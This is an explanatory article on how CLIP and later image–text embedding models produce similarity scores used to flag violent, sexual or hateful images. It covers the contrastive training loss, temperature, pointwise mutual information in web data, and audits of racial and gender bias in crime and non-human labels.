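# Similarity in image–text embeddings as a judgment of what is violent, sexual or hateful

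## How image–text models turn resemblance into a number

An image–text embedding model uses neural networks to place pictures and text in one mathematical space, so that a computer can measure how closely a picture and a text are related. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. People use such models to search photo collections with words, sort images into categories, clean training data for other AI systems, and flag images that a service does not want to show.

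In outline, an engineer flags images by picking a few words, say "violent", "sexual" and "harmless", and using software to compute how near an image lies to each of them. Suppose a picture of two wrestlers locked together on a mat lies nearest to "violent". A filter that acts on the score will hide the picture, which a wrestling coach would object to but some parents might not. The software classifies the picture as violent even though it contains no definition of violence and nobody in the process wrote one. Who decided what the word covers depends on where the score comes from, which is partly a matter of geometry and partly of training.

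### Two encoders and one space

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tried two designs for the image encoder, an older convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into a grid of patches and processes them together. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used a version that divides a 224 by 224 pixel picture into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and returns 512 numbers. The text encoder is also a transformer and accepts anything from a single word to a sentence or two. Each encoder ends in a linear projection, a table of learned weights that maps its output into a joint embedding space. In that space, image and text embeddings have the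 same number of entries, and a program can compare them directly.

The program rescales every embedding to length 1 before comparing any two. This keeps only the embedding's direction and puts all images and texts on the surface of one sphere in 512 dimensions. The program then measures how close two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Because both embeddings have length 1, it can calculate the cosine by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products.

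That one number has to represent every way a picture and a phrase can be related, including subject, setting, mood, style and the sort of website where both tend to appear. The picture of the wrestlers may be close to "violent" because of their grip or because of something else in the frame, and an engineer can't tell which from the cosine alone.

The cosine between an image and a caption covers a narrower range in practice than its definition allows. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative value and generally found values between about 0 and 0.4. A cosine of 0.26 is therefore fairly high, and it does not mean "26 percent violent".

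Image embeddings and text embeddings sit in separate regions of the sphere. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) tested whether this gap comes from the difference between pictures and words. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second copy of the image encoder, paired 2,048 images with themselves, shifted the two sets of embeddings so that they overlapped at the start, and trained until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier could then tell the two sets apart without error. They concluded that the gap is a by-product of the training method. Because of this gap, a picture and an accurate description of it can still be far apart, and a cosine between an image and a word is hard to interpret except by comparison with other image–word cosines.

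### The training loss

These models learn by contrastive training, which pulls matching image–text pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They had first tried training a model to predict the words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Matching whole texts to images was an easier task, and it made learning about four times as efficient as with their best word-predicting baseline.

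Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and computes the cosine of every image with every text. N of those cosines belong to real pairs, and the other N² − N belong to pairings that never occurred. Writing xᵢ for the embedding of image i, yᵢ for the embedding of its own text, and τ for the temperature, the loss that training tries to make small is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

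For a given image, the left-hand fraction is the probability assigned to its true caption, calculated as that caption's share of the total across all captions in the batch. The negative logarithm of this probability is zero when the probability is 1 and rises steeply as the probability shrinks, so a low probability means a high loss. Training lowers the loss by raising the cosine in the numerator and reducing the others in the denominator. The right-hand fraction is the equivalent probability for a given caption, comparing its true image with all the images in the batch. The loss averages the negative logarithms of the two fractions, so it is called symmetric.

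The formula requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to the other 32,767, but not close in absolute terms. It also assumes that none of the other captions fits the image. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes this assumption as usually "noisy and imperfect". If a batch contains two photographs of street fights, training pushes each away from the other's caption, even if that caption fits it well.

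The only supervision in training is which texts people put beside which images, so anything the embedding space encodes about violence comes from those pairings. The loss has no term for whether a picture is violent, acceptable or fit for children.

The program divides each cosine by a number called the temperature, τ, before turning it into a probability. In CLIP, training also adjusts τ. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and kept it from falling below 0.01, because training became unstable when the cosines were multiplied by more than 100. According to Fahim and colleagues, CLIP's temperature ended up at 0.01, so the finished model multiplies every cosine by 100 before comparing them.

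### Zero-shot classification

After training, an engineer can use the same arithmetic to sort pictures into categories that nobody prepared in advance. This is called zero-shot classification because it takes no further training examples. The engineer writes a list of category names. The text encoder turns each name into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the program computes the cosine between the picture and each name. It divides the cosines by the temperature, raises e to the power of each result, and divides each of those values by their sum. The outputs add up to 1, and the program picks the name with the largest output.

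Suppose the wrestling photograph has a cosine of 0.26 with "violent", 0.24 with "sexual" and 0.20 with "harmless". These values are invented but well within the range Hessel and colleagues observed. The last three columns give the resulting probabilities at different temperatures.

| Label | Cosine | Angle | τ = 1 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| violent | 0.26 | 74.9° | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
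| sexual | 0.24 | 76.1° | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| harmless | 0.20 | 78.5° | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

At temperature 1, the three labels have nearly equal probabilities. At CLIP's own temperature, the photograph is "violent" with a probability of about 0.88 and "harmless" with a probability of about 0.002. This ratio of roughly 400 to 1 comes from a difference in angle of three and a half degrees, because each hundredth of cosine multiplies the odds by about 2.7. CLIP's temperature worked for training, where the task was to pick one caption out of tens of thousands, but there is no particular reason it should give a sensible degree of confidence about three words that an engineer typed in.

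The probabilities also don't measure how close the picture is to any of the labels. Subtracting 0.20 from all three cosines gives 0.06, 0.04 and 0, but leaves the last column unchanged. A picture with almost no relation to any of the labels can therefore produce the same 0.88. That figure is one label's share of the total across the listed labels, so it changes when the list changes.

Zhai and colleagues proposed a loss that avoids this competition. Their model, SigLIP, judges separately whether each image–text pair matches. It multiplies the cosine by a learned number, adds a learned offset (which starts at −10, because nearly all pairs in a batch are mismatched), and passes the result through a sigmoid function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. An image can therefore score low on "violent", "sexual" and "harmless" all at once. However, each score still reflects whether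 the text and image are likely to have been paired on the web.

Zero-shot classification works well for recognising things. Radford and colleagues' model, CLIP, reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories. This matched a well-known earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. CLIP did much worse at counting objects, reading German traffic signs and spotting tumours in lymph nodes, and Radford and colleagues described it as weak on several "specialized, complex, or abstract tasks".

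The wording of the labels also matters. "Boxer" in a list of pet breeds means a dog, but a text encoder given only that word could just as easily place it near an athlete. Putting each label into the sentence "A photo of a ..." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 such sentences added another 3.5. These gains can be measured because ImageNet's images are already labeled. To measure accuracy for "violent", an engineer first has to find people who agree on which images are violent.

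### Three uses of an embedding

Caption matching, concept scoring and training a classifier on the embedding all start from the same list of numbers, but the standard each applies comes from different people. It is not always clear from reports of "CLIP filtering" which method was used.

In caption matching, the program compares an image with the text that came with it or with a proposed caption. Hessel and colleagues built a measure of caption quality this way. They take the cosine, set any negative value to zero and multiply by 2.5, so that scores range from roughly 0 to 1; a cosine of 0.26 becomes 0.65. On a set of 17,000 expert ratings of captions, the measure agreed with the raters better than earlier measures did, even though it had no human-written captions to compare against and they did. It was weaker on news captions, which require knowledge of things outside the picture. These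 results are good evidence that the cosine tracks whether a literal description fits a picture, but they do not automatically extend to words like "violent" or "hateful", which often depend on who is doing what to whom, and why.

Concept scoring, usually done as zero-shot classification, compares an image with a list of words chosen independently of its caption. The person who runs the software supplies the list. The usage example on OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14* page, which hosts one of the CLIP models, passes in "animals", "humans" and "landscape", and the same line of code would accept "violent" or "obscene". The training data have already determined which images lie near each word, so the software can score an image for "violent" without anyone having to decide what counts as violent.

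The remaining option is to train a small classifier on the image embedding instead of comparing it with text. People label some images as acceptable or unacceptable, and a simple method such as logistic regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best separates the two groups. The labellers' examples then determine the boundary, and it is possible to count how often the labellers disagree. The encoder still limits the classifier's accuracy, because images with similar embeddings are hard for a small classifier to tell apart.

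Radford and colleagues compared concept scoring with trained classifiers across a wide set of ordinary recognition tasks. Scoring with only the category names did about as well, on average, as a classifier trained on four labelled examples per category. A classifier trained on the full set of labels usually scored 10 to 25 points higher.

### The encoders in use in 2026

CLIP is more than five years old and has several families of successors. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's open models, which keep the sigmoid loss and add other losses, including one for writing captions. The training data come from a collection of 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages, though 90% of the training pairs come from English web pages. The researchers filtered the data to reduce biased associations with sensitive attributes. At a comparable size, SigLIP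 2 classifies 78.2% of ImageNet images correctly without further training, compared with 68.3% for CLIP.

For Meta's alternative, *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately kept most of CLIP's architecture and changed the data, drawing on web pages from around the world with the help of concept lists in more than 300 languages. Other recent encoders include *Perception Encoder* (2025) and *TIPSv2* (2026). In November 2026, *When Does Sharing Work?* still described contrastive training with two encoders as the dominant approach to general-purpose visual representations.

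Commercial services have moved towards a single model for every kind of input. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) introduced one that covers text, documents, images, video and audio. In *Gemini Embedding 2*, Choi and Duerig (2026) presented Google's counterpart, offered for classification as well as search. Google's model uses one shared transformer instead of two encoders, and it accepts a mixture of pictures and text as a single input. The technical paper by Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) gives a contrastive loss much like CLIP's, with cosines divided by a temperature.

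In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) describe Google's open model of October 2026. They added small penalties that steer the absolute size of the similarities, so that scores suit tasks with a fixed threshold. They also added a term that pushes unrelated items towards right angles. A cosine from such a model should be easier to interpret on its own than one from CLIP, but people still have to decide where to set the threshold for "violent".

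Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, lists 28.8 million downloads for one of OpenAI's original 2021 CLIP models and about 3,200 for one version of MetaCLIP 2. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, so these figures don't show how many people use each model. They do suggest that audits of the 2021 model describe software that is still widely used, even if their results need to be checked again on SigLIP 2 or Gemini.

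## How associations in web data become distances

If contrastive training went perfectly, the similarity between an image and a text would equal their pointwise mutual information (PMI) in the training data, plus a constant. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would by chance. A text that appears beside an image three times as often as chance has a PMI of ln 3, about 1.1. PMI is 0 if the text appears beside the image exactly as often as chance, and negative if it appears there less often.

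Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state this result for CLIP's loss, building on earlier work. Writing p(x, y) for the probability of drawing image x together with text y from the training data, and p(x) and p(y) for the probabilities of drawing each on its own, the best possible similarity is

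$$\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

### Why the loss leads to PMI

The task is to pick out which of N texts came with a given image, when the rest came from unrelated pairs. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a text y is the one that came with image x is proportional to how common y is beside x divided by how common y is overall, which equals p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y)). Dividing by overall frequency accounts for the fact that a text that is common everywhere could easily be in the batch by accident.

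The left-hand fraction in CLIP's loss gives each text a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its cosine divided by τ. The loss is lowest when these probabilities are correct, so the exponential must be proportional to the ratio above. Taking logarithms shows that the cosine divided by τ equals PMI plus a number that is the same for every text but could differ between images. The right-hand fraction, which picks an image for a given text, gives the same equation with a number that is the same for every image but could differ between texts. Both equations hold only if the number is the same for all images and texts.

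SigLIP's loss classifies each image–text pair separately as real or not. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) shows that PMI plus a constant also minimises this kind of contrastive loss. The constant is the logarithm of the odds that a random pair in the batch is real. For a batch of 32,768 pairs, it is about −10.4, close to −10, the starting value of SigLIP's learned offset.

The average of PMI over all real pairs is the mutual information between images and texts. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes CLIP's training as raising a lower bound on this quantity. Training therefore strengthens whatever associations help match pictures with captions, whether they concern dog breeds or criminals. *A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that rotating both encoders' outputs together leaves every cosine unchanged, so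 none of the embedding's 512 numbers has to stand for violence.

### A worked example

Suppose a crime word such as "thief" accompanies 1% of the images in a dataset. It accompanies 3% of the images of people in group A and 0.5% of those in group B. (The figures are invented, but they fit together if A makes up a fifth of the images and B the rest.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the word | 3% | 0.5% |
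| Ratio to the overall rate | 3 | 0.5 |
| PMI | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 |
| PMI × 0.01 | 0.011 | −0.007 |

The two PMI values differ by ln 6, about 1.79, and the constant cancels. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, that becomes a difference in cosine of about 0.018, or roughly one degree.

A one-degree change in the angle between an image's embedding and a label's can change which label CLIP picks. Suppose a picture of someone in group B has a cosine of 0.20 with "thief" and 0.21 with "harmless". If those are the only two labels, CLIP picks "harmless" with a probability of 0.73. Suppose another picture is identical except that the person belongs to group A, and its cosine is 0.218 with "thief" and still 0.21 with "harmless". CLIP then picks "thief" with a probability of 0.69.

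PMI also doesn't account for how common a word is. In this example, 3% of group A's pictures come with the word "thief". Suppose "portrait" accompanies 30% of the images in both groups, which gives it a PMI of 0. A perfectly trained model would place group A's pictures nearer to "thief" than to "portrait" and give "thief" a probability of 0.75, even though people wrote "portrait" beside those pictures ten times as often. The classifier that Uesaka and colleagues analyse corrects for this by adding the logarithm of each label's overall frequency. Ordinary zero-shot classification leaves that term out.

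### Why a real encoder only comes close

Almost every photograph occurs only once in the training data, so the encoder cannot learn a frequency for that photograph alone. It has to treat similar pictures alike, and people's appearance is part of what makes pictures similar. This is how a statistic about a group affects an individual's score.

An embedding can also hold only a limited number of separate associations. The PMI values for all images and texts form a table with a row for each image and a column for each text. Uesaka and colleagues show that embeddings of d numbers can reproduce such a table exactly only if its rank, the number of independent patterns in it, is at most d + 1. CLIP's embeddings have a few hundred numbers and its training data had 400 million pairs, so some error is unavoidable, and words used in similar ways have to share directions. An association between a group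 and "robber" is likely to affect "thief" as well, regardless of what is in the captions containing "thief".

Text with a broad meaning adds to the difficulty. Uesaka and colleagues note that "a photo of dogs" fits many different pictures but gets a single point on the sphere. The same is true of "violence", which covers boxing, war and domestic abuse.

They tried replacing the single point with a weighted set of points, which can in theory approximate PMI to any precision. On 13 ordinary recognition tests, the average accuracy of classifiers trained on the embeddings rose from 67.0% to 69.0% for models trained on 3 million pairs, and from 77.9% to 79.1% for models trained on 12 million. Using a single point seems to reduce accuracy only slightly at recognising things like flowers or aircraft, but the tests included no categories like "violent" or "criminal".

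### What people wrote beside the images

PMI reflects what people wrote, whether or not it was correct. If a newspaper captions a man's photograph "robbery suspect", the image–caption pair adds to the association between robbery and men who look like him, even if the police later let him go.

Much of the text comes from alt text, the description that a web page supplies for blind readers' screen-reading software. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, describe how poor it often is: many pages have none, and others fill the field with file names, stereotypes or terms meant to attract search engines. They examined LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million image–text pairs taken from web pages, which its makers intended as an open counterpart to OpenAI's unpublished data. (The makers had used CLIP's own similarity scores to decide which pairs to keep.)

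The search page that came with the dataset returned pornographic images for "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "Latina". Birhane and colleagues counted captions to check whether the search software caused these results. Of 34,516 entries containing "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia, 34% also had a term from a short list of sexual words in the caption or web address. The figure was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "nun". The dataset's makers had put the overall share of NSFW material below 1%.

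The percentages are rough. The word list included "hot", which would also match "photo" and "hotel" if the software searched for strings of letters rather than whole words. The dataset's image-based flag rated most of the suspect "Desi" entries as unlikely to be NSFW. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the flag was unreliable, but a crude word list could produce the same disagreement. They also found offensive text paired with harmless pictures, and contrastive training uses these pairs in the same way as any others.

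Two years later, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M with its larger successor, LAION-2B-en, which has 2.3 billion pairs with English text. A hate-speech detector flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from the first dataset and 0.344% of 12.8 million from the second. Even allowing for sampling error, the rate rose by at least 12%. As Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, LAION had also lowered the minimum CLIP score for inclusion from 0.3 to 0.28, so the increase in size may not be the cause.

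*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the audit, looked at the images paired with these captions. It found a correlation of only 0.23 between how hateful the detector rated a caption and how unsafe LAION's classifier rated its image. Some captions about sexual violence against women accompanied inoffensive photographs.

### Who appears beside crime words

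Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, annotated the people in the 376 million images they could still download. These annotations describe whom the images show, which hate-speech rates don't measure. An object detector drew a box around each person it found, 277 million in all. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size, and kept about 200 million.

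To label gender, they had three AI models that can answer questions about pictures examine 3 million boxes. They trained a classifier on 100,000 of these, nearly all of which had been given the same label by all three models, and used it to label the rest. For race and ethnicity, they first searched the captions for country names and related terms in seven categories. They kept a picture for training only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. They kept a third of the candidates for "Black" but fewer than 3% of those for "Latino".

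The labels record how people look to others, which may differ from how they describe themselves. When two people labelled 648 of the images by race or ethnicity, they agreed with the classifier about as much as with each other (0.64 against 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The race label was "unclear" for more than half of all the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues then took the images whose captions contain any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of them with its share of the dataset. Adding 1 to the change gives the ratio inside the PMI formula, so their results convert directly:

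| Perceived group | Change in share | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 | 0.12 |
| White | −22% | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| East Asian | −22% | 0.78 | −0.25 |

People who look Middle Eastern are in a similar position to group A in the worked example. At a temperature of 0.01, a perfectly trained model would place their pictures about 0.014 closer to crime words than it would place pictures of White people. Men's share of the crime-captioned images was 57% higher than their share of the dataset.

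The word list is broad enough to include "acquittal", "suspect" and "prosecution" as well as "murderer". It also includes "battery", which in most captions probably means the kind that powers a phone. The counts therefore show which groups are mentioned near talk of crime, but are little help in finding out what anyone is accused of.

Negative language in general followed a similar pattern. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those beside images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women, and people who look Middle Eastern had the highest share of any ethnic group at 40%. However, the hate speech detector that Birhane's team had used gave higher scores to captions beside images of women, partly because its training focused on hatred of women and immigrants. Many of its high scores went to pornographic text.

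Some of the skew is in the pictures themselves. Girrbach and colleagues had another model describe each person without seeing the original caption, then calculated PMI between groups and the topics of these descriptions. Firearms and the military were among the topics most strongly associated with Middle Eastern men, and pregnancy and flowers were among those most strongly associated with White women. The describing model may itself be biased, but the result suggests that correcting the captions would not remove every association.

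### How much the counts predict

Girrbach and colleagues tested whether such patterns carry over into models, using gender and 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women among captioned images showing only women or only men. They then measured how much closer the word was to images of women than to images of men in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M.

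A linear fit predicting the second measure from the first explained 71% of the variation between words when the test images came from LAION-400M itself, and 57% and 64% with two outside sets of images. The comparison was repeated with two versions of Stable Diffusion, a system that generates pictures from text, by counting the women in 100 generated pictures per word. The fit explained 63% and 64% of the variation there, although those models had trained on parts of a larger LAION dataset.

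In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues compared models instead of words and reached a compatible result. They measured whether 131 CLIP models, trained on 26 datasets, placed one group of people or things closer than another to pleasant words and images. The training dataset predicted the strength of these associations better than anything else they examined, and the design of the network made little difference.

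Girrbach and colleagues report that 60–70% of gender bias is predictable from the data. This percentage measures how well the counts predict differences between words, not whether training copies, weakens or exaggerates a bias. If a model doubled every association in its training data, a straight line would still fit perfectly and the figure would be 100%.

### What the counts leave unexplained

Words that appear about equally often with women and men tend to lie closer to men in CLIP's space, which the counts alone would not predict. Words with a very strong male association in the data lean even further towards men than the straight-line fit predicts. PMI would predict some of this second effect, because it depends on the logarithm of a ratio, which changes fastest when a word almost never appears with one gender. But fitting a curve raised the explained share by only one to three percentage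 points.

The fit is also worst for the words that matter most in judging content. Of 59 crime words, all but "felony" leaned towards men in both the data and the model, but the size of a word's lean in the data poorly predicted its size in the model. Girrbach and colleagues call their results for race inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough beside people who were not White.

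In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane and colleagues compared two CLIP models with the same architecture, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on the larger LAION-2B-en. They gave both models 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts against a white background, and had them choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, including "criminal". The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14% with the smaller dataset to 77% with the larger one, and the share of Black women from 21% to 41%.

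The average probability of "criminal" for Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65. A rise of 0.05 percentage points in hateful captions seems far too small to explain this, but the underlying change in the embeddings may also have been small. For a single picture, a shift of about 0.019 in cosine relative to the other labels would change the probability by that much. This shift is almost the same size as the gap between groups A and B. Whether crime words accompany Black men more often in LAION-2B-en is a separate question, and neither audit counted those words.

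The training data can't be the whole explanation. According to Girrbach and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by Birhane's team covered 14 models and found that the direction of the effect depended on the model. Moving to the bigger dataset made some large models 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, but it made some smaller models less likely to apply such labels.

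Ghate and colleagues also found that models that did better on standard recognition tests tended to associate men more strongly with pleasantness, even though the captions in LAION-400M are more negative about men. The 131 models were trained on many datasets, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that counting negative captions is not enough to predict what a model will associate with a group.

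Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect links could produce some of the unexplained part. If "captain" often appears near "sailor", and "sailor" appears with men, "captain" may move towards men without appearing beside them. The limited size of the embedding would make this more likely. The training procedure may also strengthen some associations more than others.

Part of the gap may also come from measurement. Gender labels contain errors, and a single word can have several meanings. Changing only the test images moved the explained share from 57% to 71%. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that bias varies between regions of CLIP's embedding space, so the measured bias of a single model can depend on the test images. Separating these causes would require training CLIP models from scratch on datasets that differ only in which words accompany which people.

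## From a similarity score to a verdict: labels, reference points and thresholds

Training determines how close a picture lies to a phrase. To use that similarity to decide whether to hide the picture, someone has to choose the labels, or a set of examples, to compare it with, and then the score at which the filter acts. Each of these choices can reverse the verdict on a picture without changing its embedding.

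### The label set

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI tested CLIP on 10,000 photographs of faces from FairFace, a dataset balanced by age, gender and race. Of the 21 labels, 14 combined one of seven races with a gender. The other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP had to assign one of these labels to every face, because zero-shot classification has no option to leave an image unlabelled.

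CLIP put 4.9% of the faces in one of the four non-human classes. It also put 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women in one of the three crime classes. The results by race were:

| FairFace label | Non-human class | Crime class |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
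| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black faces were by far the most likely to get a non-human label, but White and Indian faces were the most likely to get a crime label. Later accounts sometimes confuse the non-human labels with the full set. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) gives 14% as the share of Black faces that received any of the seven offensive labels, but that figure covers only the four non-human ones. The share for all seven is 30.8%, close to the figures for White faces (30.4%) and Indian faces (32.0%). However, combining the labels treats "gorilla" and "thief" as the same kind of mistake, which few people would accept.

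The crime column doesn't match the captions in LAION-400M, where crime words appear less often than average beside people who look White. OpenAI's unpublished data may have been different, but competition between labels could also be part of the reason. A face gets the label "criminal" if it is closer to "criminal" than to any of the race and gender labels, so a weak match with the correct label can be enough to cause this error. In a separate test by Radford and colleagues, CLIP correctly identified race for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of the others. People who write captions in English seldom mention that someone is White, so CLIP may match faces only weakly to "White man".

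CLIP gave crime-related and non-human labels most often to people under 20. It put 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 in one of these classes. When the researchers added the label "child", that figure fell to 4.3%. The rate halved for ages 10 to 19, from 29.5% to 14.7%, and barely changed for people in their thirties (13.9% to 13.4%).

The arithmetic of zero-shot classification explains the drop. Suppose a boy's photograph has a cosine of 0.22 with "thief" and 0.21 with "Latino man". With only those two labels, CLIP gives "thief" a probability of 0.73. If "child" is added with a cosine of 0.24, its probability is 0.84 and that of "thief" falls to 0.11. The photograph's cosine with "thief" has not changed, so someone who used the same model to search a photo collection for "thief" would find the boy ranked as high as before.

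Label sets have a large effect on ordinary tasks too. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP 515 images from surveillance cameras and at least six descriptions to choose from. It picked the right description 91.8% of the time. When they added a nearly right description, such as "parking lot with red car" for a car park with a white car, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added description for 40.7% of the images.

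The wrestling photograph from the beginning has a similar problem, because none of the labels "violent", "sexual" and "harmless" describes it well. Adding the label "wrestling match" would probably fix this. But photographs of real assaults in which one person pins another down might also match that label, and an engineer can find out only by testing the new list of labels on pictures that people have already sorted.

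### Retests on later encoders

The 2021 percentages come from one model and one list of labels. Several groups have since run similar tests on other encoders, usually with changes to the list.

*DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of choosing training data, tested crime labels and non-human labels separately on two of its own models. The non-human labels had almost disappeared, with neither model giving them to more than 0.2% of any group, but both models still gave crime labels. The first model, trained on filtered web data with blurred faces, gave them to 24.3% of White faces in FairFace and 4.4% of Black faces. The second, whose training data also included four outside collections without blurred faces, gave them to 35.3% of Southeast Asian faces and 16.8% of White faces. White faces therefore had the highest rate of crime labels with the first model and the lowest with the second.

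Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues repeated the 2023 portrait test, in which "human being" is the only inoffensive label, on CLIP models of several sizes. Among the models trained on LAION-400M, tested with the same labels and photographs, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" ranged from 12% for the largest model to 99% for one of the smaller ones.

The increases of 65% and 69% that Girrbach and colleagues quote for Black and Latino men also come from this work. Those figures are percentage points, so the relative increases are much larger. When the training data grew to LAION-2B-en, the share of Latino men whom the largest design labelled "criminal" rose from 2% to 71%. Birhane and colleagues warn that using different labels, such as a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse results like these.

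*The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, 2025) summarises a Meta team's tests on videos of people who had supplied their own age and gender. The labels were "people", "face" and the thousand ImageNet categories, which are mostly animals and objects and were not written with people in mind. The team counted a result as harmful if most of the five closest labels were offensive when applied to a person. At least three of the five had to come from ImageNet's categories, so the list itself probably raised the rate of harmful results for everyone.

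It doesn't explain the differences between groups. The overall rate was 72.9% for people with the darkest skin and 21.6% for people with lighter skin. For BLIP-2, a newer model than CLIP, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to women about twice as often as to men, while BLIP-2 gave them to men more often. The most common harmful labels from OpenAI's largest CLIP design were primates, so the near-zero rates in the DataComp and LAION tests do not show that the problem is gone for every model and list.

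Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested crime and animal labels on three multilingual versions of CLIP. They report more gender bias than in the English-only models, but some numbers in their text contradict their tables, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither they nor the three groups above tested SigLIP 2 or Google's Gemini embeddings. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, an audit from October 2026, still includes "criminal" and "thief" among its test words for newer encoders.

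### The reference point

An engineer may use example pictures instead of words as the reference point. The software can average the embeddings of a few thousand approved pictures and score each new picture by its cosine similarity to that average. The method needs no violent or sexual pictures, which are unpleasant to collect and sometimes illegal to hold.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, proves that safe examples alone cannot determine whether a higher score means safer. Write μₛ for the average embedding of the safe items and μᵤ for the average of the unsafe ones. Both averages are normally shorter than 1, because embeddings that point in different directions partly cancel out. The expected score of a safe item minus the expected score of an unsafe one is

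$$\Delta=\frac{\|\mu_s\|^2-\mu_u\cdot\mu_s}{\|\mu_s\|}$$

where ‖μₛ‖ is the length of the safe average. The score puts safe items higher on average only if Δ is positive. That depends on μᵤ, which the engineer hasn't measured.

The sign of Δ can reverse, as an example with two numbers per embedding shows. Two safe pictures have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), which average to (0.6, 0). Two unsafe pictures have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which average to (0.8, 0). Then Δ = (0.36 − 0.48) / 0.6 = −0.2. Each safe picture has a cosine of 0.6 with the safe average and each unsafe picture has a cosine of 0.8, so the filter rates both unsafe pictures as safer than both safe ones.

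If the unsafe pictures are instead at (0, 1) and (0, −1), their average is (0, 0), Δ is 0.6, and the same score sorts all four pictures correctly. The safe pictures are the same in both cases, so the engineer can't tell from them alone which case applies.

The sign could reverse if the approved pictures are more varied than the forbidden ones. Photographs of weddings, tractors and soup have little in common, so their average may represent something general, such as "ordinary photograph with people in it". A picture of a street fight could match that quite well.

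Scoring each item x by x · (μₛ − μᵤ), which uses both averages, fixes this. The expected gap between the scores of safe and unsafe items is then the squared length of μₛ − μᵤ, which is never negative. It is 0.04 in the first case above and 0.36 in the second. Safe items therefore score at least as high as unsafe ones on average, but the scores of individual items can still overlap.

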